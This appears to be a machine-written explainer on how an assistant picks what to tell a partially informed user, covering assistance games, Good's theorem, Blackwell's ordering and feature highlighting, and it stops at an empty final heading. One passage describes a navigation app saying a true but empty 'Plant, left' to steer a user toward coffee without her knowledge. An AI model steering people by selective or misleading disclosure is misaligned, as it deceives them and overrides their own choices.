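# Assisting people who see only part of the situation: what an AI assistant should show, leave out or change

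## The problem of helping someone who sees only part of the situation

An AI assistant often has information that the person it is helping lacks. A navigation system receives traffic data for roads the driver cannot see, and a coding agent reads log files that its user will never open. The assistant then needs a rule for whether to show the person everything, a selection, a summary, or a version altered to suit the way they read. Researchers in decision theory, game theory, human-computer interaction and AI safety have studied this choice, mostly with mathematical models in which two parties share a goal but have unequal information.

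A phone app guides a user through a room she cannot see. The camera takes in most of the room, but speech is slow and she is walking, so the app can name only one nearby object at a time, such as "table, right". In these models, the *state* is the set of facts that matter to her decision, whether or not anyone sees them, such as where the furniture stands and whether the floor is wet. An *observation* is what a party receives about the state. The app receives a camera image, while she receives the spoken words, the feel of the carpet and the hum of a fan. She has a *partial observation* because what she receives leaves some of the state unknown, and so does the app if a cupboard hides one corner from the camera. Her *belief* is the set of probabilities she assigns to the possible states after her observations. *Private information* is what one party observes and the other does not. The app's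 private information is the camera image, and hers includes where she is trying to go.

### Four limits on the user

Four different things can stand between her and a good decision, and they call for different help.

The simplest reason she sees only part of the situation is that the information never reaches her. She cannot see the table, and telling her about it solves the problem. A *bandwidth limit* is a fixed cap on how many items she can take in. The one-object rule is such a cap, so the app can mention the table only by leaving out the step. An *attention cost* is the effort of following the information, even when there is no cap. The app could read out forty objects and she could hear every one, but following them takes effort that she needs for walking, and after a while she will ignore some of them. She may also misread what she hears. If she always imagines two metres as shorter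 than it is, she hears "table, two metres" and stops too early. More words of the same kind do not help, and the app may do better to change the number it speaks.

Real cases often combine these problems, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, a fuller description of the room supplies the missing facts but takes more attention to follow. Models of teamwork have long been able to represent some of these problems. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) assigns a penalty to each message and allows for noise, delay and cognitive burden in how the receiver interprets it.

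### The assistance game

The standard model of assistance began with a narrower gap in knowledge. An *assistance game* is a model in which user and assistant share one reward function (a score for how well things go for her) that only the user knows at the start. The assistant has no interest of its own to set against hers. It simply lacks the information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the game as a tuple, which in the notation used here reads:

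⟨S, {Aᵁ, Aᴬ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states, and Aᵁ and Aᴬ are the sets of actions available to the user and the assistant. T(s′ | s, aᵁ, aᴬ) is the probability that state s changes to s′ when the user takes action aᵁ and the assistant takes action aᴬ. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and one of them, θ, describes this user. R(s, aᵁ, aᴬ; θ) is the reward both receive. The first state and θ are drawn from the distribution P₀, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At every step, both parties see the state and each other's actions. The only thing the assistant doesn't know is θ.

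Even in this simple version, the user's actions also carry information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a user who makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.51, she would do best working alone by making two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if the robot starts with all values of θ equally likely and takes two paperclips as a sign that θ exceeds one half, it will put θ at 0.75 on average and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Her objective doesn't explicitly include teaching the robot, but she benefits from teaching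 it because they share a reward.

A policy is a rule that determines what a party does based on what it has observed. An *optimal policy pair* is a policy for the user and one for the assistant that together achieve the highest expected shared reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has an optimal policy pair that depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. The assistant does not need to track anything else about the user, because she already sees everything the assistant sees.

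### When each party sees only part

The phone guide does not fit that model, since its user cannot see the room. For such cases Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study the *partially observable assistance game*, or POAG. The tuple gains a set of possible observations for each party, Ωᵁ and Ωᴬ, and a rule O(oᵁ, oᴬ | s′, aᵁ, aᴬ) that gives the probability of each pair of observations. A policy now starts from a party's own history of observations and actions, and an optimal policy pair maximises

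E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᵁ, aₜᴬ; θ) ].

The assistant has no private information, in their definition, if one could work out its observations from the user's alone.

The assistant's action aᴬ appears inside O, so what the user observes, and therefore what she believes, depends on what the assistant does. When the app says "table, right", the only effect is on her belief. Physical acts can affect her beliefs too. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that visibly tries to open a door it knows is locked, which changes nothing except that the user learns about the lock.

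She can also learn from what the app leaves out if she knows how it chooses what to say. If it always names the nearest obstacle, she can infer from "table, right" that nothing is closer. Emmons and colleagues prove that a user who knows the game and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs about the state, meaning that things she thinks are 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time. Instead of knowing the policy, she could have calibrated probabilities over the possible policies. Someone new to the app would find it hard to meet either condition.

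Each party may now have to signal to the other. The assistant has a picture of the situation to convey, and the user knows θ and whatever she alone has felt or heard. Neither can predict the other's actions from the state of the room alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains why. Each party's next action depends on what it has seen so far, so the other needs a joint belief about the state and that history. Since this applies to both parties, each one's beliefs about the other's beliefs also matter, and so on without end. A belief about θ is therefore no longer enough for the assistant, though it was in the fully visible game.

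A user and an app that share the same goals can still settle on a bad arrangement. Every optimal policy pair is an equilibrium, meaning neither party could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, but many equilibria are bad. If the user ignores the app, the app gains nothing by choosing its words well, and if the app's words are random, the user is right to ignore them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* also compares two situations in which a private signal has the same accuracy, 0.8, and finds that whether the signal is worth acting on depends on the penalty for miscoordination.

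### How hard it is to find the best pair

POAG is a name for a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, a model in which several agents share one reward and each acts on its own observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first version 2000) established how much harder such problems are than those with a single decision-maker. The table compares its results for a fixed number of steps with those of *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*.

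| Who sees what | Complexity class |
|---|---|
| One decision-maker sees the whole state | P-complete |
| One decision-maker sees part of it | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more see different parts, and messages are costly or impossible | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more see different parts and share every observation at no cost | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, and their observations together fix the state | P-complete |

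Computers can solve problems in P in time that grows as a power of the problem's size. The known exact methods for PSPACE-complete problems can take exponential time. No method can solve NEXP-complete problems in time that grows only as a power of their size, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, an exponential of an exponential.

In the proof by Bernstein and colleagues, two agents each see one randomly chosen position in a large grid, and each must name a tile for that position without knowing the other's. They avoid a penalty only if their tiles match when the positions are the same and fit together when the positions are adjacent. Because the agents can't compare positions, they need to share a complete, consistent tiling of the grid to be safe against every possible pair, and the grid is exponentially larger than the description of the problem.

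Finding an optimal policy pair for a POAG is therefore NEXP-hard in general, as Emmons and colleagues note. If there is no fixed last step, the exact problem is undecidable, although *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method for getting within any chosen margin of the optimum in finite time. These are worst-case results, and a designer can work out by hand the best policy for a phone guide with three objects.

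When the parties share all their private information, the problem reduces to that of a single decision-maker (see the table's last two rows). If communication is free, no other policy beats telling everything, because a party who has heard more can always act as if she had heard less. The fully visible assistance game is easier for a related reason. Its only private information is θ, which the user learns once at the start, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a one-agent problem with |S| · |Θ| hidden states.

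The assistant cannot always solve this problem by talking more. Emmons and colleagues prove several results for a channel wide enough to carry everything a party has observed, but they note that communication takes the user's time and effort and that the two parties will sometimes misunderstand each other. The phone guide's user faces the same limits. When sending messages takes time or effort, the complexity of the general problem returns to NEXP.

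### Three aims for the assistant

In the models, success means a high shared reward. Designers of real assistants can choose among at least three aims: giving the user accurate beliefs about the state, helping her make a good decision on a task the assistant knows she has, or getting her to take one particular action. Often a single message serves all three, but it is easy to construct cases where no single message does.

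She stands at the door and wants to reach a chair by the window. Two routes lead there, one on each side of a pillar. A low table juts into either the left or the right route, with equal probability. A piano stands in one of the four corners, each equally likely, well clear of both routes. A tall plant beside the left route leaves plenty of room to pass, and she remembers it from last time. The app may name one object and its place.

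Before the app speaks, she faces eight equally likely layouts. Naming the piano leaves two of them, and naming the table leaves four. If designers score the app on the accuracy of her beliefs, for example by the probability she gives to the true layout, it will name the piano, because that probability is then 1/2 rather than 1/4. She then walks into the table half the time. If they score it on whether she reaches the chair unhurt, it will name the table, and she will take the clear route every time but never find out that the room has a piano.

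Suppose instead that the table is on the right and the app has already chosen the right-hand route. A coffee machine stands there, her past behaviour suggests that she likes coffee, and the gap looks wide enough to squeeze through. Saying "Table, right" would send her left, so the app says "Plant, left". This is true but tells her nothing new, and if she treats any warning as a reason to keep clear, she will go right. Whether this helps her depends on whether she wants coffee today and whether she has, for instance, a bad knee that the app has no record of.

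Steering a user towards an action is only as good as the assistant's estimate of θ. If the assistant knew θ for certain, picking the action that maximises R and leading her to it would be much the same as helping her decide. But in an assistance game the assistant starts out uncertain about θ, and the user's own choice is one of the few ways her private information can affect the decision.

Emmons and colleagues give examples of both gaps from everyday computing. In the first, a user must choose between two settings for a command. A long manual page gives the exact value of each, and a short summary shows only which is better. The manual leaves her with more accurate beliefs, but in their model the summary can lead to better choices on average, because she errs more often when two options look close. In the second, the assistant can see which versions of a software package will work on the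 user's system but cannot tell her, so it removes the rest from the list she sees. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) focuses more on the choice of actions. It treats the assistance game as one in which the assistant recommends actions that the user could not identify herself. The assistant can also defer to her.

### From hidden goals to partial observation

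The assumption that both parties see everything goes back to the early models. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described a "hidden-goal" problem in which the assistant sees the world and the user's actions but not her goal. The paper made the world fully visible for simplicity, and its authors expected that extending the model would be fairly straightforward. In their version the user is part of the environment and follows a fixed policy, so she has no reason to teach the assistant. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning made her a second player but kept the world fully visible. *NOPA* (2023), which concerns home assistants, still described a world visible to both agents as the common assumption in earlier work on unknown goals. A 2020 definition of the assistance game allowed for partial observation, but its implications went unstudied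 until *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), about whether an AI system lets a person switch it off, and the work of Emmons and colleagues.

Since then, the largest practical advance has come from work on fully visible settings. In *Assistance Zero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals where earlier studies had fewer than 20. Their method trains a neural network to predict the reward and the user's next actions, then searches ahead through possible moves. With a simulated user, the assistant cut the number of blocks the user had to place or break from about 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80%. A standard reinforcement learning method gave almost no help. The assistant also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful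 as an expert human. But the player and the assistant see the same grid of blocks, and the assistant lacks only the plan of the house.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who sees a changing state, such as her current preference, and an assistant that sees only her actions. It gives the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for this setting. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes full planning over beliefs as intractable while an assistant is running, and gives an exact solution for problems in which a single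 step can resolve the assistant's uncertainty.

In both of these, the assistant lacks information. The phone guide also needs a model in which the user lacks it. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, propose a general framework for interface design that covers both cases, and they point out that nobody can solve it in general. Existing methods restrict the problem, commonly by assuming that the assistant already has a model of how the user behaves.

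## Why more information should never hurt, and where the argument fails

The simplest rule for an assistant is to show the user all the information it has. A theorem supports that rule for a user who reasons perfectly and decides alone. It says that free information she gets before choosing never lowers her expected reward. Philosophers call it Good's theorem, after a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, but *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument to a 1931 article by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had already set it out in a note he never published.

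### A bridge that may be closed

A driver wants to reach a town across a river. The bridge is open with probability 0.8. Heading for the bridge is worth 10 to her if it is open and −20 if it is closed, because she then has to turn back and loses the afternoon. A detour is worth 3 either way. If she knows nothing more, heading for the bridge is worth 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · (−20) = 4 on average, more than the detour.

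With a reliable sign at the junction, she crosses when it shows "open" and takes the detour when it shows "closed". This earns her 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 3 = 8.6, so the sign is worth 4.6 to her.

The sign would help her even if it were sometimes wrong. Suppose it shows the right word with probability q, whatever the state of the bridge. Following it earns her 10.2q − 1.6 on average, or 7.58 if the sign is right 90% of the time. On 2% of her trips, that sign will show "open" at a closed bridge and she will lose 20. As Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now*, the theorem concerns only the average she can expect beforehand. If the sign is right between roughly 45% and 55% of the time, she does best to ignore it and head for the bridge.

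A second driver reads the sign the wrong way round. With a perfect sign, she takes the detour when the bridge is open and drives up to the bridge when it is closed, which earns her 0.8 · 3 + 0.2 · (−20) = −1.6 on average. With no sign she would have earned 4. A more accurate sign makes things worse for her, since she loses only 0.58 on average with the 90% sign.

### The proof

Write P(s) for the probability of state s, R(s, a) for the reward of action a in that state, and P(o | s) for the probability that she receives observation o. Without the signal, the best she can earn is

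maxₐ Σₛ P(s) R(s, a).

With it, she can pick a different action for each observation, so she earns

Σₒ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) P(o | s) R(s, a).

Let a\* be her best action without the signal. She could ignore the signal and take a\* after every observation. She would then earn the same as before, since the probabilities P(o | s) add up to 1 in each state. Choosing the best action for each observation can only match or improve on that. So she never loses by receiving a signal, and she gains whenever some observation would make her prefer another action to a\*.

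### Which of two signals is more informative

The same idea lets one compare two signals. A *garbling* of a signal is a second signal that someone could produce from the first without knowing the state. For a signal P and a second signal Q, Q is a garbling of P if there is a rule g, the same in every state, such that

Q(o′ | s) = Σₒ g(o′ | o) P(o | s) for every state s.

The 90% sign is a garbling of the perfect one, because a clerk who cannot see the bridge could produce it by reading the perfect sign and swapping its word one time in ten.

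The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that P is worth at least as much as Q in every decision problem, whatever the user's prior beliefs, if and only if Q is a garbling of P, meaning P with added noise. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) writes this relation as P ⪰ Q and calls it the standard way to compare how useful signals are. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) stresses that the order has two meanings, one about value in decisions and one about how a signal could be produced.

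One half of the proof repeats the argument above. A user who receives P can apply the noise g herself and then act as she would have acted on Q, so she can't do worse with P than with Q. The other half is harder, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short version. Each signal makes certain patterns of behaviour possible, where a pattern lists the probability that she takes each action in each state. If Q is not a garbling of P, Q allows some pattern that P does not. The patterns possible under P form a closed convex set, so a plane separates them from this extra pattern. The coefficients of that plane serve as the payoffs of a decision problem in which she does strictly better with Q than with P.

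The driver's beliefs also help explain why noise cannot help. If she thinks the bridge is open with probability p, her best option is worth the larger of 3 and 30p − 20, which are equal at p ≈ 0.77. Her beliefs after seeing the sign must average out to the 0.8 she started with. With the 90% sign, p rises to 0.97 when the sign shows "open" and falls to 0.31 when it shows "closed". A more informative signal spreads these beliefs further apart around the same average. Plotted against p, her best payoff is flat and then rises. Because this curve never bends downwards, spreading the beliefs can't lower her average payoff. A signal that only moved her between 0.78 and 0.82 would be worth nothing, since she would cross anyway.

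Extra information can be worthless even when it is quite accurate. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives an example with two equally likely states and a reading that is right three times in four. The user scores 1 for naming the state correctly. She averages 0.75 with one reading and still 0.75 with two independent readings, because a second reading that disagrees with the first only brings her back to even odds, which gives her no reason to change her answer. In the bridge example, where the stakes are different, a second such reading adds about 0.19.

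Blackwell's ordering leaves most pairs of signals unranked. In the room with the pillar, for example, nobody could work out where the table is from knowing where the piano is, or the reverse. A user walking to the chair wants to hear about the table, while a piano tuner would want to hear about the piano, so an assistant that must choose between them needs to know something about the user's task.

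Blackwell's ordering also doesn't account for how people interpret a signal. If the words on a perfect sign are swapped, it shows "closed" when the bridge is open and "open" when it is closed. Each version is a garbling of the other, so the ordering ranks them as equally informative. A driver who knows about the swap earns 8.6 with either sign, but one who doesn't know earns 8.6 with the original and −1.6 with the swapped one.

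### What the proof takes for granted

The proof relies on five premises about the user and the way information reaches her. Each can fail for real people.

- She can take in everything. If she has time to read three lines of a roadside board, a fuller board that moves the bridge to line four takes away the one fact she needed.
- Attending is free. Once reading the sign costs her more than 4.6 in effort or delay, she does better to drive past it.
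- She updates correctly. The driver who reads the sign backwards loses 5.6 by having it.
- She chooses without error. If she makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, exact figures can serve her worse than a note of which option is better, as in the example of the manual page from Emmons and colleagues.
- Nobody's choice of signal carries a message. When an assistant removes the software versions that won't work from a list, the shorter list can lead her to a better choice than the complete one.

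Ahmed and Salow note that Good's proof requires the user not only to update correctly but also to know in advance that she will. They cite 1989 work by Geanakoplos in which taking a signal at face value, forgetfulness and wishful thinking each make free information harmful. Some imperfections are harmless, though. A driver who glimpses the sign through fog may become more confident that the bridge is open without being certain what she read. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (online 2022) extends the theorem to such uncertain evidence, provided that the driver revises her beliefs by a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

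Ahmed and Salow's own, stranger counterexample uses a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A person who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. For 60 cents, she can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or one that pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, she values each bet at 50 cents and buys neither. Suppose the hand is at 53. If she glances at it, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she now values the bet on even at 67 cents, buys it and loses. When the hand is at an even position, she bets on odd and loses for the same reason, so looking always costs her 60 cents.

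She could avoid this if she noticed that she had learned exactly "52 to 54", because only a hand at 53 would have taught her that. So the example works only if she can't tell precisely what she has learned. Some philosophers reject that description of blurred eyesight, and Ahmed and Salow accept that the matter is unsettled. They think this doubt is enough to stop Good's theorem from being a platitude. In its place, they recommend making one's act depend on the answer to a question. A car that takes the detour whenever the bridge is closed does this for the driver, and gives her 8.6 even if she misreads every sign.

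The theorem needs further premises even for idealised reasoners. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that it fails for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to give each state a single probability, on the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose. Good also assumed that looking does not affect anything the outcome depends on. Reading a sign does not change whether a bridge is open, but other people may change their behaviour when they know what someone has learned.

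### When several people decide

*On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* treats this as a main difference between deciding alone and deciding among competitors, who may react to what a decision-maker learns. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) study an outsider, the "maven", who has information relevant to a game he does not play. They ask which outcomes he can make the game's only equilibrium by choosing what to pass on. Emmons and colleagues cite this paper for the finding that, when players' interests compete, making something common knowledge can leave every player worse off.

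An example shows how public information can do this. Two farmers each own a field, and a flood will destroy one of the two harvests, with equal chances. The surviving harvest is worth 100, and each farmer values an amount of money at its square root. If they agree beforehand to split the surviving harvest, each gets 50, which they value at about 7.1. Suppose instead that, before they can sign, a forecaster announces which field will flood. The farmer with the dry field then refuses to share, so one farmer ends up with a value of 10 and the other with 0. Before the announcement, each could therefore expect an average of only 5 instead of 7.1, and both would have paid to prevent it.

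The proof for one person fails here because ignoring the forecast works only if both farmers do it. Each would promise to ignore it, but once it is public, one of them gains by breaking the promise. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out another difficulty with games that have several equilibria. The equilibria can have different payoffs, so there is no single figure to compare before and after the information arrives.

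In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) identify a class of games without this problem. In these games, one combination of payoffs is at least as good for everyone as any other the players could reach with the information they have. They prove that this combination is an equilibrium outcome, and that no equilibrium under coarser information gives any player more. Assistance games meet this condition because all players share one reward, so the highest attainable reward is best for everyone. The farmers' game doesn't, since any split that gives one farmer more gives the other less. Bassan and colleagues also show that the condition is necessary in the sense that, for any range of attainable payoffs without a single best combination, there is a game with that range in which some player prefers an equilibrium under coarser information to every equilibrium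 under finer information.

For games with a shared reward, Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) made the link to garbling exact, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* applies their theorem to a user and an assistant. Better information never lowers the reward of an optimal policy pair. With two parties, though, garbling must be defined more carefully. Suppose the phone guide's app can see the table but cannot speak, and its user sees nothing. Giving her the app's image and leaving the app blind would count as a garbling under the ordinary definition, because the new pair of observations can be produced from the old pair without looking at the room. Yet she would now avoid the table every time. The theorem therefore allows only "coordinated" garblings, in which each party's observation receives its own noise. The noise for both parties may depend on a shared coin toss that is independent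 of the state.

With that restriction, the proof again works by imitation. Under the richer information, each party can add the missing noise to its own observation and then follow its part of the best pair of policies for the poorer information. Together they earn as much as before, so the best pair of policies under the richer information earns at least that much. One party may do better by using what it now sees, but because they share a reward, both gain, whereas the farmer with the dry field gained at the other's expense. A similar argument covers messages, because a pair with more messages available can leave the new ones unused. Lehrer and colleagues, like Bassan and colleagues, consider only games in which everyone acts once and at the same time. Emmons and colleagues extend the result to games with many steps, provided that one compares the assistant's whole policies and not its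 single acts.

All of these results concern the best the two could do together. Suppose an assistant sends a car to meet its user at a station. Meeting at the north exit is worth 8. Meeting at the south exit is worth 10 if the lift there works and 4 if it doesn't, with equal chances, and missing each other is worth 0. If neither knows whether the lift works, both should go north. Now suppose the user sees a notice about the lift but can't tell the assistant. The best joint plan is still to meet at the north exit, so the notice is worth nothing to them. If she goes south whenever the lift works while the car waits at the north exit, they average 4. If she could send the assistant one word, they would average 9.

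*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves that a similar loss can occur when a user decides whether to let an AI system act, if she looks only at her own observations and infers nothing from the system's decision to consult her. Giving her better information can then lower the reward that both receive, even if the system responds to her as well as it can. Giving the system better information never lowers that reward, because her behaviour is fixed and the system, like the driver who reads the sign correctly, can ignore whatever it does not need.

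## Choosing a few facts for a user who can take in no more

The proof that more information never hurts assumes a user who can take in everything she receives. Someone looking for a flat cannot read forty details for each of a hundred listings, so an assistant that has read them all must pick a few to show her. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies such an assistant. It sees every feature of a case, x₁ to x_d, and shows the user at most k of them, each with its true value. It cannot summarise or recommend, so she could in principle check whatever it shows. She then acts on what she has read, and the assistant shares her goal.

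The assistant follows a rule σ that picks a set of features I = σ(x) to show for each case x, within the bandwidth limit k. A fixed rule shows the same features for every flat, such as floor area and number of bedrooms. With a case-by-case rule, the assistant examines each flat before choosing which features are worth showing. Guo and Spiess's other examples of users are recruiters who read job applications and doctors who read patient files.

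### Naive and sophisticated readers

How much the user learns depends on whether she draws conclusions from the assistant's choice of fact. Suppose the assistant has room for one line about a flat and writes "has a balcony". A *naive reader* learns only that the flat has a balcony, and fills in the rest from what she knows about flats in general. A *sophisticated reader* knows the assistant's rule for choosing facts and considers which flats would have led it to write that line. If the assistant always mentions damp when there is any, she can infer that this flat is dry.

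Let P stand for the probabilities she gives to the possible cases before reading, and x_I for the values she sees. Afterwards, her beliefs are

naive: P(x | x_I)

sophisticated: P(x | x_I, σ(x) = I).

The added condition, σ(x) = I, rules out every case in which the assistant would have picked other features. Each reader then takes the action with the lowest expected loss under her beliefs. If P is accurate, the sophisticated reader does at least as well on average as the other under any given rule, because she correctly uses one more piece of true information. Guo and Spiess expect real people to be a mixture of the two.

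### Show what is unusual about this case

Guo and Spiess's general model allows any loss, but in most of their results the user's task is to estimate every feature, and her loss is the sum of her squared errors. The assistant then aims to make her beliefs accurate. When it knows her task, this can lead it to choose the wrong facts, as when the phone guide named the piano and left out the table. Guo and Spiess defend squared error for an assistant that doesn't know what she will do with her estimates. If her payoff depends on a weighted combination of the features and the assistant doesn't know the weights, the squared error is the most she can lose, given a limit on the size of the weights.

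Suppose each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), the features are independent, and feature i is present with probability pᵢ. A naive reader who sees the features in I knows those exactly. Her best estimate of any other feature is pᵢ, so her loss is

Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ)², summed over the features she does not see.

Showing a feature removes its term from this sum. The assistant should therefore show the k features with the largest (xᵢ − pᵢ)², which are the ones that deviate most from what she expects. A fixed rule can't depend on xᵢ, so the best one shows the features whose terms are largest on average. That average is the variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so these are the features that vary most from one case to the next.

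Suppose half of all flats have a balcony, one in twenty has damp, and the assistant can tell the user only one of these facts about a flat. The variances are 0.25 for the balcony and 0.0475 for damp, so the best fixed rule is to always report on the balcony. This leaves the user with an expected squared error of 0.0475, all of it about damp.

When the assistant chooses case by case, the reader's squared error about the balcony is still 0.25 if she isn't told about it, because her estimate of one half is equally wrong either way. In a dry flat, her error about damp is only 0.05² = 0.0025, so the assistant reports on the balcony. In a damp flat, that error is 0.95² = 0.9025, so it reports the damp and leaves her unsure about the balcony. Her expected error is 0.95 · 0.0025 + 0.05 · 0.25, or about 0.0149, less than a third of her expected error under the fixed rule. A sophisticated reader does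 slightly better because she can infer from a report on the balcony that the flat is dry, which lowers her expected error to 0.0125.

When there are many features, a naive reader still gets most of the benefit of choosing which ones to show case by case. Suppose there are a thousand independent features, each present in one case in ten, and the assistant can show fifty. Under Guo and Spiess's formulas for large numbers of features, the expected error is 85.5 if the assistant shows the same fifty in every case. If it goes through the features in a fixed order and shows the first fifty that are present, the error falls to 49.5 for a naive reader and 45 for a sophisticated one. The sophisticated reader does better because she knows that any feature the assistant skipped before reaching the fiftieth is absent.

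### Adding facts one at a time

Features of real cases are rarely independent. A user who reads the floor area of a flat can already guess the number of rooms, so a line about the rooms adds little. Guo and Spiess propose a greedy algorithm for such cases, which predicts the naive reader's response to each possible addition:

1. Start with nothing on the list. Work out what the reader would do from general knowledge alone, and what her loss would be given the true facts of this case.
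2. For each feature not yet on the list, work out what she would believe and do if she saw it as well, and what her loss would then be.
3. Add the feature that lowers her loss the most, and update her predicted beliefs.
4. Go back to step 2 until the list has k features. Stop sooner if no remaining feature would lower her loss.

The stopping rule matters because a true fact can mislead. Suppose a third of flats have only a balcony, a third have only a garden, and a third have neither. A naive reader who sees no facts gives each feature a probability of 1/3. If the flat has neither, her squared error is 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9. If she then reads "no balcony", she raises the probability of a garden to 1/2, and her error grows to 1/4. When the algorithm can show only one fact, it shows the balcony or garden if the flat has one, and otherwise shows nothing.

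The same rule can make the algorithm stop too soon. If there is room for two facts, "no balcony, no garden" would leave the reader with no error. But the algorithm tests one fact at a time, finds that each would increase the error, and shows neither. A simpler rule that shows the two features furthest from their averages gets this case right. Guo and Spiess also give an example in which the algorithm starts with the fact that helps most by itself and so misses a different pair that would have identified the case exactly.

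When features are only weakly correlated, the simpler rule is close to optimal for a naive reader. The greedy algorithm is more useful when one feature reveals a lot about another, because it doesn't use up lines on facts the reader could guess.

### When the choice of fact is a code

An assistant can tell a sophisticated reader much more by using its choice of feature as a code. In Guo and Spiess's first example, one feature is 0 or 1 and the other is 0 or B, where B is an odd number. Suppose the first is the number of parking spaces that come with a flat and the second is the cost of roof repairs in thousands of dollars, with B = 9. All four combinations are equally likely, and the assistant may show only one number. It shows the parking number if the two numbers add up to an odd total, and the roof number if the total is even.

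| Parking, roof | Assistant shows | Naive reader's guess at the other number | Her squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | roof 0 | parking 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 9 | roof 9 | parking 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 9 | parking 0 | roof 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 1, 0 | parking 1 | roof 4.5 | 20.25 |

A sophisticated reader who sees "parking 0" knows that the total is odd and that the roof must therefore cost 9. She can work out the missing number in every row, so her error is 0. A naive reader has an average error of 10.25. The best rule for her is always to show the roof, which reduces her error to 0.25.

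Guo and Spiess call the difference, 10 in this case, the *price of complexity*, meaning the extra loss a naive reader suffers when the designer optimises the rule for a sophisticated reader. In this example it equals (B² − 1)/8, so it grows without limit as the roof gets more expensive.

The *price of simplicity* is the extra loss a sophisticated reader suffers under the rule that is best for a naive one. Here, always showing the roof adds 0.25 to her loss. To show that this price can also be large, Guo and Spiess let each feature be 0 or B. If the assistant always shows the first feature, even a sophisticated reader has an error of B²/4, or 20.25 when B is 9. She would have no error if it showed the first when the two are equal and the second when they differ.

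That example relies on a tie, because a naive reader has the same error, 20.25, whichever feature she sees. The code is therefore as good for her as always showing the first feature, and a designer could use it for both readers without making either worse off. The readers' needs do conflict if the second feature is 0 or 9.1. The best rule for the naive reader is then to always show the second feature, which still leaves the sophisticated reader with an error of 20.25.

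Both examples are extreme, and the code helps less in a more natural one. Suppose two features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and only one can be shown. Always showing the same feature leaves an error of 1. Showing whichever feature is further from its average reduces the error to about 0.36. Guo and Spiess searched numerically for a good code and reached about 0.28 with a rule that divides the possible cases into intricate regions. Most of the improvement came from looking at the case before choosing which feature to show, which needs no special skill from the reader.

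A designer who does not know which kind of reader will use the assistant might want to limit the worst outcome. If a sophisticated reader never does worse than a naive one under the same rule, the worst outcome is always the naive reader's, so the safest rule is the one that is best for the naive reader.

### How hard it is to find the best rule

The best rule for a naive reader is also much easier to compute. Her response to a set of facts doesn't depend on what the assistant would have shown in other cases, so the assistant can treat each case separately. It lists every set of up to k features, predicts her loss for each and picks the set with the lowest. With 43 features and k = 3, there are 13,288 sets to try. For any fixed k, the work grows only as a power of the number of features, but it soon becomes impractical as k increases. At k = 10, there are almost two billion sets of exactly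 ten features, while the greedy algorithm needs at most 385 predictions.

A sophisticated reader interprets "has a balcony" by considering every case in which the assistant would write it. Changing what the assistant shows for one flat changes what she infers about others, so the assistant has to choose for all of them together. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule is then NP-hard, even if every feature is yes or no and the assistant may show only one. This means that no known method solves every such problem in time that grows only as a power of its size.

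Their proof starts from the known hard problem of splitting a set of points into two groups so that the points lie as close as possible to the centre of their group. They turn each point into a case and set the losses so that a good rule has only two messages left for all these cases. A sophisticated reader who gets one of these messages learns which group the case belongs to, and her best guess is the centre of that group. Finding the best rule therefore amounts to finding the best split. Like the earlier results on planning, this one concerns the worst case.

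### A trial on 1,521 homes

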